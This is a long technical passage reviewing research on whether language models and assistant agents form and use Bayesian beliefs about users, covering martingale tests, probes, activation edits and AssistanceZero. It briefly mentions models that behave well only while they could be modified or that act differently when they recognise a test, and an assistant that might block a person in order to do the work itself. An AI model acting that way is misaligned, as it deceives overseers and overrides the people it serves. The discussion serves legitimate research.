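The martingale property, described earlier for coin forecasts, also applies to beliefs about the user. If x is the next observation, the expected next belief is

Σ P(x) · P(A | x) = Σ P(A, x) = P(A)

where the sums run over everything the agent might observe. When P(A) is 0.8, the user discards the next file with probability 0.78, which raises P(A) to 0.923, and keeps it with probability 0.22, which lowers P(A) to 0.364. The weighted average is 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364 = 0.8, as it should be.

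Suppose an assistant updates correctly on discarded files but ignores kept ones. Its expected next belief is 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.8, or 0.896, up from 0.8, so it can predict before seeing any evidence that it will become more confident. The weights in this check must be the assistant's own forecasts. If real users discard more than 78 per cent of files, a Bayesian assistant's belief will also rise on average, because its model of the users is wrong.

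For each test, some policy passes without making any inference.

| Test | A policy that passes without inference | A policy that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Order of evidence | Deletes once discarded files outnumber kept ones by two | Looks only at the latest file |
| Reliability of evidence | Looks up how many files to wait for with a "careful" or "careless" user | Deletes after two discarded files, whoever the user is |
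| Stated prior | Repeats the stated base rate and ignores the files | Counts files and ignores the base rate |
| Price of information | Pays up to a thirteenth of the stated harm | Pays up to 1 for any answer |
| Martingale property | Always reports 0.8 | Raises its belief after a discarded file but never lowers it |

Combining the tests eliminates many of these policies. The one that repeats the base rate fails the reliability test, and the one that pays a thirteenth of the harm fails when the number of files changes. Changing several quantities at once makes the test harder. With a prior of 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a harm of 100, the Bayesian assistant waits for 12 discarded files before it deletes the folder without asking. A network that had learned a separate correction for each change would have to combine them correctly to reach that number.

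### Martingale tests of language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used the martingale property to test models that learn from examples in a prompt. In one experiment, each model saw 50 results from a biased coin and continued the sequence many times. The results a model generates contain no new evidence about the coin, so they should not shift its forecasts on average.

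When Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models generated 25 more items, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. More models drifted out of that range when they generated 100. In a version with normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that this kind of learning is Bayesian.

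The drift over long sequences is less damaging than the failures over short ones. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each item, it would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one error over 25 items and a 63 per cent chance over 100. Falck and colleagues make the same general point, so they kept the sequences short and removed outliers. The models they tested are also several generations old.

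A later test looks at how beliefs change as models reason in words. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, gave six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, questions about future events, contested opinions and the acceptance of conference papers. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated the confidence expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted a straight line,

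change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

and took the slope M as their score. If the martingale property holds, M is zero. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, so high beliefs tended to rise, relative to low ones, as the reasoning continued. The average was 0.037 per step for future events and 0.103 for contested opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall.

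A positive M does not always indicate faulty updating. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to events that happen 80 per cent of the time, and 0.4 to events that happen 20 per cent of the time. Good evidence will then move its probabilities away from 0.5 on average, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. But He and colleagues found that scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions, which counts against this explanation. Their experiments provided no new evidence during the reasoning, so the results show that reasoning tends to strengthen models' initial beliefs, but not how models respond to a user's choices.

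### Approximately Bayesian?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail tests of order invariance and of the martingale property, but argue that these failures matter only to the extent that they worsen forecasts. They measure this as extra log-loss compared with an exact Bayesian forecaster. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 2/3, and a model forecasts 0.60 after seeing the evidence in one order and 0.73 in the other. Its average extra loss is about 0.014 bits, and averaging the two forecasts removes nearly all of it.

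After 256 examples, two Qwen2.5 models had an extra loss of 0.020 and 0.011 bits on sequences with two possible outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits on sequences with four. The larger model had the smaller extra loss in both cases. The models' forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a program that repeats the observed frequencies. The difference was greatest when the models had seen few examples, because that program gives zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred. This is good evidence that the models forecast as though they had a prior, but weaker evidence that they compute a posterior, because the Bayesian forecast for two outcomes is just (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1), which a counting rule can produce.

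A model can have a small average loss and still make errors that matter when the stakes are high. Suppose the true probability that the user needs the folder is 0.01 and the assistant believes it is 0.001. This error adds only about 0.02 bits of log-loss. But if a wrong deletion has a payoff of −500, the assistant will delete the folder without asking, for an expected payoff of 4.9, when asking would give 8.9. For the two-outcome and four-outcome sequences, Chlon and colleagues mixed 1 per cent of a uniform forecast into the models' forecasts before scoring them, which limits the penalty for such extreme errors.

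### Coherent answers from GPT-5

Newer models state more coherent probabilities than people do. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares GPT-5's answers with those 553 people had given to the same questions about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in 2020. Thinking Biden is more likely to win both Ohio and Michigan than to win Ohio is a conjunction fallacy. People made this error in 58.5 per cent of such judgements and GPT-5 in 18.8 per cent. For "or" questions, where the combined event should be at least as likely as either part, the error rates were 57.5 per cent for people and 18.7 per cent for GPT-5.

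The probabilities that each candidate would win a given state should add up to 100 per cent. People missed this total by 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5 almost never missed it. But the model could see its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could have got the total right by subtraction. None of the questions introduced new evidence, so a fixed list of coherent probabilities would have passed every check in the study, even though it could not learn anything about a user.

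### Separating beliefs from decisions

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether recent models learn from evidence and whether they act on what they learn. Each model receives a table of past cases, with up to five yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome, and gives a probability that a new case will be positive. In separate conversations, it labels the new case positive or negative under nine pairs of penalties for false positives and false negatives.

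The researchers split the loss from bad decisions into a belief loss and an optimisation residual. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, a false positive costs 7 and a false negative costs 3. A positive label has an expected cost of 2.8 and a negative label 1.8, so negative is better. If the model states a probability of 0.8, acting on it would mean choosing positive, and the extra expected cost of 1.0 is the belief loss. If the model chooses negative anyway, it makes the right decision, but one its stated belief does not support. The optimisation residual is then −1.0, and the total loss is zero.

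The table shows the average loss with five features, as a percentage of the largest possible loss. The parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Total loss | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
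| Llama 4 Scout | Thinking | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | None | 9.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

GPT-5.5 stated about equally good beliefs with and without reasoning, but its decisions followed from those beliefs less reliably without it. The Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.5 settings in the first three rows had no loss with zero or one feature. These models respond to the evidence and the stakes, at least when the prompt states both explicitly.

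The remaining loss may come from a different assumption about the data rather than from poor inference. In the simulator, the probability of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not say so. Sun and colleagues rescored the answers against the share of positive outcomes among past cases with exactly the same features. By this standard, the loss of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 2.1 per cent to roughly zero. Its decisions are therefore consistent with a program that finds the matching cases and counts the positives, with no prior or posterior. When two of the five features are present, there are only about five matching cases, so a Bayesian forecaster would give its prior considerable weight.

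### When stated and acted-on beliefs differ

Sun and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for good decisions only. On a weather-warning task, its total loss fell by 18.4 percentage points but its belief loss fell by only 2.0. When the trained model had to state a probability before deciding in the same conversation, its total loss fell by only 3.2 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that training may have produced a shortcut that bypasses the belief. That fits the results, but the model may instead have improved a belief that guides its decisions but that it doesn't report accurately.

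A model's decisions can reveal a belief that the model doesn't report. As the penalty for a false positive rises relative to that for a false negative, a model with a fixed belief should switch from positive to negative labels once, and the switching point shows what the belief is. GPT-5.5 with reasoning never switched back. With five features, Qwen 3.6 gave a consistent sequence in only 44.5 per cent of cases, and no single belief could justify its decisions in the rest.

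Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied this idea to less artificial questions. They asked models about patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and the likely results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each of 500 cases per topic, asking for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers.

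For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They remained accurate for subjects and kinds of bet that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probabilities that capable models stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief, so these models' stated beliefs seem to differ only modestly from the beliefs they act on.

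But a single number can explain all of a model's answers without being a posterior. A network that rated each patient's risk by age alone, ignoring the rest of the medical record, would also appear to have a coherent belief if it based all 16 answers on that rating. A coherent belief makes the model's behaviour easier to predict, but testers need to change the evidence to find out whether the belief responds to it correctly.

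### What a passed test leaves open

Falck and colleagues point out that nobody can check everything the martingale property implies, and the same is true of the other requirements. A test that used three priors, three levels of reliability, four levels of harm and every possible history of up to four files would cover 1,116 situations, and a network could pass by memorising the right action for each. Memorisation becomes an unlikely explanation if the tester chooses the numbers at random from wide ranges after training. A network could still pass by adding up the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each file, but that should count as inference because it applies Bayes' rule in another notation.

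Even so, such tests would not show how an assistant treats user C, who discards related files but still needs the folder, unless a tester thought to include a user like her.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Hubinger and colleagues describe a deliberate form of this, in which a network behaves well only while it risks modification, but a model could do this without any hidden objective. Sun and colleagues' prompts list the costs and explain how the model's stated probability will be scored, like a statistics exercise. A model might calculate carefully because it recognises that format, then respond out of habit when a user asks it to free up disk space. A tester could put the same quantities into an ordinary request, for example by having the user mention that the folder contains the only copy of her thesis. If the model made the same decisions as in the explicit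 version, format recognition would be a less likely explanation for them, unless the model also recognised the disguised test.

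## Does a language model that acts like a Bayesian hold and use beliefs?

Behavioural tests don't show how a model reaches its answers, but researchers who have the model's weights can examine its internal workings. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this with the fine-tuned flight-booking models. They mainly compared two copies of Gemma 2 9B. The Bayes-trained model learned from the ideal assistant's recommendations, and the oracle-trained model learned from the flights users actually wanted.

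They set four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker:

- Behaviour: it recommends what the ideal assistant recommends.
- Representation: its activations encode the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user.
- Use: if someone changes the encoded belief, the recommendation changes to match.
- Choice: it turns the belief into a recommendation by expected utility.

### Agreement and errors

The Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time, and the oracle-trained model 69 per cent. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change these rates. This fits the rule that the order of exchangeable evidence shouldn't matter, but the test is weak because an average can stay the same while many individual recommendations change.

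The models' errors are more informative. When the Bayes-trained model disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to that assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to its last choice. The oracle-trained model gave these choices 48 and 26 per cent. An agent that ranked flights by expected utility with some noise would also tend to confuse the best flight with the second best.

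### What a probe adds

To look for beliefs, the researchers trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. For each of the four flight features, a probe was trained to predict the probabilities that the ideal assistant gives to the five possible preference weights. Before layer 15 of 42, the probes did no better than guessing equal probabilities. The beliefs became readable between layers 15 and 25.

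The probe's KL divergence from the ideal assistant's belief before the fifth recommendation fell to 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the oracle-trained one. Guessing equal probabilities would give a divergence between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. Probes could also partly predict how much the latest choice had changed the ideal assistant's belief, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.53.

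When the original Gemma was given the same conversations without fine-tuning, the probes scored close to a uniform guess. Fine-tuning therefore put something like the ideal assistant's belief into a form that a simple probe can read. In the small recurrent networks discussed earlier, by contrast, researchers could often read beliefs almost as well before training as after it.

But the model may not have calculated that belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose it keeps a tally for each feature, adding the chosen flight's value and subtracting the rejected flights' average. In the earlier example, the user chose a flight with a duration of 0.2 and a price of 0.7. The rejected flights averaged 0.3 and 0.8, so the tally is −0.1 for both features. If the model used these tallies as preference weights, it would favour flight E in the next round, as it would using the posterior. A probe could read an approximate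 belief from the tallies even though the model had considered no hypotheses about the user. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't compare the models with a rule like this.

Repeating a round would help distinguish an exact posterior from the tally. Simulated users never make mistakes, so a repeated choice contains no new evidence and would leave an exact posterior unchanged, but the tally would count that choice twice.

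The probes also read each feature's weight separately, which is enough to calculate expected utility but not to update the belief correctly. If the user in the example then chooses flight E, her choice rules out one of the four remaining hypotheses. Separate probabilities for the duration and price weights would still imply a 1/9 chance that this hypothesis is true.

### Changing the belief

A model can encode a belief without using it, so the researchers also changed the model's activations. To represent the belief that a user wants cheap flights, for example, they averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the ideal assistant believed this most strongly. They mixed this average equally with the model's own activations across eight layers and 33 tokens (units of text), starting at the user's feedback in the fourth round. They did this for both directions of each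 feature.

The ideal assistant, given the same new belief, would change its recommendation in 31 to 38 per cent of conversations. The researchers measured the model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often it switched to the right flight when it should have switched and how often it kept its recommendation when it should have kept it. A model that never switches has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

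| Belief injected | Into the Bayes-trained model | Into the oracle-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own version | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| The other model's version | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Injecting a random vector of the same size changed almost no recommendations, so the effect in the Bayes-trained model depended on which vector the researchers injected, not just on disturbing the model. The model usually failed by keeping its old recommendation. When it switched, it chose the right flight in 83 to 85 per cent of cases.

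The random vector doesn't rule out every other explanation, because conversations in which the user clearly wants cheap flights share more than the posterior. For example, in most of them she has probably chosen cheap flights, so their average activations would also contain a strongly negative price tally. The edit also represents near certainty about one feature, so it doesn't test whether the model responds correctly to different degrees of belief.

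The edits had to cover many tokens to work well. In trials with one feature, replacing the activations of four tokens across eight layers gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, while replacing those of 32 tokens in a single layer gave 0.75. This suggests that the information is spread across the text more than across layers. Steering, a common method that adds a fixed direction to the activations, reached at most 0.59. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

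The oracle-trained model's score of 0.52 (the appendix gives 0.54) is hard to interpret. The model agrees with the ideal assistant more than twice as often as chance, so it must use the user's earlier choices. The researchers selected the layers and tokens for the Bayes-trained model, so the edit may have missed where the oracle-trained model stores this information. But using the Bayes-trained model's version of the belief in the same place raised the score to 0.61, so edits there can influence the oracle-trained model.

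This gain is good evidence that the Bayes-trained model's activations contain more useful beliefs than the oracle-trained model's. The fall from 0.77 to 0.61 when the Bayes-trained model received the oracle-trained model's belief is weaker evidence, because the Bayes-trained model may be worse at reading a belief in another model's format. The oracle-trained model stayed well below 0.77 even after receiving the better belief, which suggests that it uses beliefs less effectively, although the difference in format could also contribute.

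Other work confirms that fine-tuning can disconnect a model's decisions from information it still encodes. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict sequences that depended on two hidden variables, then fine-tuned them on decisions that required only one. After supervised fine-tuning, probes were 98 per cent as good as before at reading the information about the unneeded variable that was relevant to the next token, but the model's decisions were only 15 per cent as sensitive to that variable as before. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original model preserved that sensitivity. The parallel with the oracle-trained model is imperfect, because a flight assistant does need the user's preferences to make its decisions.

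### As Bayesian as its beliefs allow?

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested how the models turn beliefs into choices. They used probes to read the models' beliefs and gave those beliefs to an explicit program, which recommended the flight with the highest expected utility. The table shows how often the program's recommendation matched the ideal assistant's, and how much this improved on the model's own recommendations.

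| Base model | Training | Program's agreement (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian | 86 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Oracle | 78 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bayesian | 86 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Oracle | 82 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian | 80 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Oracle | 74 | 6 |

From the Gemma results, the researchers conclude that the Bayes-trained model is as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker. They attribute its shortfall from the ideal assistant mainly to imperfect beliefs, while the oracle-trained model also doesn't use part of what it encodes. Llama shows the same pattern. They say the overall pattern holds across the base models, but Qwen doesn't fit this part of it. Explicit calculation helped Qwen's Bayes-trained version as much as its oracle-trained one, and injecting beliefs into the Bayes-trained version had almost no effect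 beyond chance.

Even for Gemma, "as its beliefs allow" refers only to the beliefs that linear probes can read. As the researchers acknowledge, such probes set only a lower limit on what a model encodes. If a better probe found more accurate beliefs, the program might agree with the ideal assistant more than 86 per cent of the time, and the model would then be using its beliefs less well than it seems. A program that is right 86 per cent of the time and a model that is right 84 per cent of the time could also give different answers in up to 30 per cent of conversations. In fact, their choice probabilities were fairly close, with a KL divergence of 0.106, compared with 0.354 for the oracle-trained model.

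Another result is in tension with the conclusion. In conversations where the probe read a more accurate belief, the models' choice probabilities were no closer to the ideal assistant's. The researchers reply that this doesn't show that the belief is irrelevant, since some sets of flights are so nearly tied that a correct calculation gives no clear winner. That is reasonable, and the injection experiment is better evidence about whether the models use the belief. But the result means that the claim that the models go from belief to choice nearly optimally depends more on matching averages than on tracing the calculation within a conversation.

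The second half of the conclusion is easier to support, because no experiment shows the model multiplying a prior by a likelihood. The explicit program starts from a finished belief, so it tests expected utility but not Bayes' rule. The injected belief affects the fifth recommendation, but the experiment includes no further choices to test whether the model combines the new belief with new evidence.

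The results are also limited to the flight task, where the assistant can't ask questions. A model could therefore meet all four requirements without being able to identify when information is worth the effort of getting it. The researchers leave open whether the findings hold in less structured tasks, or in tasks with no exact Bayesian solution.

### All the evidence at once

There are two ways to calculate the same posterior. An assistant can update after every choice and keep only the result, or it can wait and combine all the evidence at once:

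P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) · P(c₁ | O₁, θ) · … · P(cₙ | Oₙ, θ)

where cᵢ is the user's choice from the flights Oᵢ in round i. A transformer can look back at the whole conversation, so it doesn't need to store a running posterior.

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether Gemma's behaviour more closely resembles updating step by step or using the feedback from all previous rounds at once. They blocked some of the connections through which later text draws on earlier text. One mask let the final recommendation draw on all previous rounds but prevented the model from passing feedback from one round to the next. Agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84 to 68 per cent. The other mask let each recommendation draw only on the feedback from the round before, as step-by-step updating would require, and agreement fell to 56 per cent. Blocking the same number of connections at random reduced agreement to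 between 28 and 38 per cent, about the level of chance.

The results fit gathering all the evidence at once better than they fit updating step by step, but both masks hurt performance, so the model seems to use neither method in pure form. Part of each drop may come from the model never having trained with connections missing. In Llama and Qwen, the step-by-step mask again did more harm, but by a smaller margin.

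Gathering the evidence all at once would not make the model less Bayesian, since the posterior is the same. It would help explain why the researchers had to edit so many tokens, because a belief that the model reconstructs from the whole conversation may not be stored in any one place.

### Beliefs without special fine-tuning

The original Gemma showed almost no sign of the ideal assistant's beliefs after a few flight choices, but language models can track hidden quantities given much more data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, random processes whose output depends on a hidden state. Across 40 such processes, linear probes at the best layer explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance in the exact belief state, which is the posterior over the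 hidden state.

Editing was also easier than in the flight task. Balcells and colleagues changed the belief in one layer for the last one to ten letters. When they edited a layer in the final third, the models' predictions usually moved towards those the new belief implied, while an unrelated belief did not have this effect. But the belief determines the next letter's probabilities, so the edits could have worked by changing an encoded prediction. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead. Probes also scored surprisingly well on many simplified sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one, so part of a high score can come from remembering recent letters.

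Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, connect edits and evidence in one formula. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers in keeping with a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and steered its activations towards or away from that persona. They describe the log odds that the model adopts the persona as

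log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and the researchers fit the other four numbers to the model's behaviour. Steering acts like a change in the prior, and examples act like evidence. The formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.98, including the number of examples at which the persona took over.

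Evidence in this formula adds up more slowly than Bayes' rule requires for independent examples. Under Bayes' rule, every discarded file in the disk-tidying example multiplies the odds by three, however many came before. Under the formula, if α were 0.5, 100 examples would count only ten times as much as one. A Bayesian who considered the examples partly redundant could also discount them, so the slower growth alone doesn't rule out inference. But the formula fits averages over many questions and covers only two alternatives, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles a single case. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some other models it had no clear effect.

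An edit can also change more than the researcher intends. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 read random numbers from a normal distribution and predict the next one. As the average of the numbers changed, the model's activations followed a curve. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from those for an average of 300 towards those for 700, the predictions at 500 had far too wide a spread. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to the correct value. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief about anger.

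A straight-line edit to what an assistant thinks the user wants might therefore also change how sure the assistant is, and so whether it asks the user. The half-and-half blend in the flight experiment was also a straight-line edit, so some of the gap between 0.77 and a perfect score may come from a flaw in the edit rather than from the model failing to use a belief.

### How much evidence a belief is worth

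Two beliefs can give the same prediction but change by different amounts after the same new evidence. With a uniform prior, one head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss. Another head raises the first probability to 0.6 and the second to only 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models update their estimates in this way. They gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either a list of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, then added new tosses and measured how much the models' estimates changed.

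They express a belief's weight as the number of new tosses it is worth:

w = m · a/S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is the effect of the old proportion of heads on the final estimate, and S is the effect of the new proportion. For a Bayesian who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, the old proportion has four times the effect of the new one, so w is 64. It makes no difference whether the 64 tosses came as a list or a summary.

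Presenting the tosses as a list or as a summary made a large difference in the language models. They gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the tosses were listed, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized. The larger models were no closer to 64 than the smaller ones. The weight also depended on whether the question was about the next toss or the next hundred, although a Bayesian would answer both from the same posterior.

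Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate the answer afresh from the text rather than keeping a count of the evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from everything after the list. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, but its prediction kept only 34 per cent of its dependence on the list. If those 16 tosses had stored a running summary, the prediction should have kept more. This agrees with the masking results in the flight task, where Gemma also seemed to depend on access to the original evidence.

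They also inserted beliefs by steering. In two models with 8 billion parameters, a belief inserted once at the end of a list produced the intended prediction and persisted through a neutral passage about a library. But after 16 new tosses, it kept at most 12 per cent of its effect in one model and 24 per cent in the other, while beliefs from real tosses kept 42 and 43 per cent. In Qwen 3.8 27B, most of whose layers carry a running state from one token to the next, the inserted belief lasted at least as well as one from real tosses. An inserted belief that produces the right recommendation may therefore still fail to behave like a posterior when the user makes her next choice.

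The same problem can arise when an assistant replaces a long conversation in its memory with a summary. If the summary records that the user discarded 48 of 64 files, the assistant may give the right forecast but revise it too quickly or too slowly when she starts keeping files. In tests of commercial models, GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both about the right weight. Reasoning in words largely removed the error in the three open models tested with it. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, so they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were summarized or listed in full. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

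## Does building a reward posterior into the network close the gap?

Beliefs inside a language model are hard to find and edit partly because nobody designed a place for them. A designer can give a network an output for the probability of each hypothesis about the reward, or a layer that passes a belief to the part that chooses actions. Either design makes the belief visible, but whether the agent acts on it depends on how the parts connect.

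### A house with a hidden plan

In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues train an assistant for a block-building game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The house is built in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. The two can't talk, so the assistant must infer the plan from what the person builds and breaks.

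The reward parameters θ are the plan, and there are more than 10^400 possible plans, far too many to list with a probability for each. Both players receive a reward of 1 when either places or breaks a block correctly, and −1 when either does so incorrectly. If a location should hold stone with probability p and should otherwise stay empty, placing stone there has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the assistant should wait.

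### Four heads and a search

The network reads the history h through a shared body, which feeds four output layers, or heads:

- The policy head gives a probability π to each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the future reward, V.
- The reward-parameter head gives each location a probability for each block type.
- The human-action head predicts the person's next action.

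In training, the assistant chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and records which actions turn out well. AlphaZero uses this kind of search to play chess and Go, where the rules are known. In the building game, the next state depends on the person and the reward depends on θ, so AssistanceZero uses its heads to predict both.

Each simulation starts at the current history and picks the assistant action a with the highest

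Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

where Q is the action's average result so far, N counts how often the search has tried something, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the policy head considers likely but the search has rarely tried. The search then samples a human action, works out the next state, and estimates the reward by averaging over the probabilities for θ. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new history, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. Finally, it adds the result to the average of every action on the path.

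After each imagined human action, the network computes new probabilities for the plan. Waiting can therefore have a high value if the person's next move is likely to reveal something useful, as in the equation for belief states. The search also scores the person's imagined move with the updated probabilities, because her move is evidence about θ. With the old probabilities, the search would count her move as a mistake if she placed stone where the assistant had expected air.

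Training minimises the sum of five terms:

KL(π_search ‖ π) + 0.01 · (V − G)² − 3 · log p(θ | h) + λ · KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − log p(a_H | h)

The first term moves the policy head towards the search's choices. The second compares V with G, the discounted reward that followed. The third and fifth are log-losses on the true plan and on the action the person took, a_H. The fourth penalises any difference between the reward-parameter head's prediction and its earlier prediction for the same history, and its weight λ rises from 0 to 30 during training.

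### How much the assistant builds

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that improves the policy directly from reward. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with new houses and a simulated person. Each PPO version after the first keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share built by assistant (%) |
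|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Reward only for its own actions | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| Extra training on block types | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| AssistanceZero, search off in the test | 80.2 | 158 | 27.3 |

The researchers think PPO struggled because its reward signal was so noisy. The shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the plan is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding only the assistant's actions reduces the noise, but the result is no longer an assistance game. The researchers warn that such an assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

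When the researchers added a goal-prediction head to the best PPO version, the assistant's share of the house fell from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent, and no other PPO version with this head did better. So training a network to output a posterior over the person's goals doesn't ensure that its policy uses it well. AssistanceZero connects the two through search, which uses the posterior to find better actions for the policy head to copy.

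### The simulated person as a likelihood

AssistanceZero's reward-parameter head learns what the person's actions mean from a simulated person, not from a likelihood that someone wrote down, so a poor simulation should lead to a poor posterior. The researchers built eight simulated people and compared them with recordings of 18 games by five real people. The table shows four of the simulated people. A lower prediction loss means that the simulated person better predicts what real people do when they build alone.

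| Simulated person | Prediction loss | House completed in 20 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, PPO | 12.23 | 100 |
| Reward maximiser, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100 |
| Imitator | 1.89 | 71 |
| Imitator with search | 1.98 | 91 |
| Real people | – | 95 |

The PPO maximiser approximates the common assumption that people choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β × value), and it predicted real people worst. The researchers trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated people and tested every assistant with all eight. In most pairings, the assistant reduced the person's work without reducing how much of the house the pair completed. The assistants trained with reward maximisers did worst, and those trained with imitators that also searched did best.

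For the final comparison, the researchers chose the imitator with search listed in the table. With its help, the simulated person needed 179 block actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced the number only to 241, but it had just nine games of expert help to learn from.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the others itself. A revised belief about the plan would explain this, but so would a learned rule such as "undo the rest of the row".

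### What the reward-parameter head guarantees

The theorem about the best forecaster implies that a perfectly trained reward-parameter head would output the correct posterior probability of each block type at each location, given the simulated person and the training houses. In practice, the head tended to overfit to the houses it had most recently been trained on, probably partly because of the training schedule. The program played 256 games at once, each lasting up to 1,500 steps, and kept only about the last 1,000 steps of each, so the head was learning from a few hundred houses at any moment.

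The penalty for departing from earlier predictions slows this overfitting. Suppose the correct probability of stone is 0.9 and the earlier prediction was 0.5. With the final weights, the prediction that minimises the two relevant loss terms is only about 0.54. Over repeated rounds, the prediction can still approach 0.9, because the penalty disappears once old and new predictions agree. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18.1 per cent of the house instead of 25.2 per cent, although the margins of error overlap.

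Predicting each location separately also loses information. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be three or four rows high, and the fourth row would contain ten stones. The true posterior gives a probability of one half to all ten stones and one half to none. The head can only output 0.5 for each location, as it would if the ten stones were independent coin tosses. This doesn't affect the assistant's estimate of the reward for its next block, because the reward is a sum over locations. It matters when the person places one stone in that row, because the probabilities for the other nine should then rise to nearly 1.

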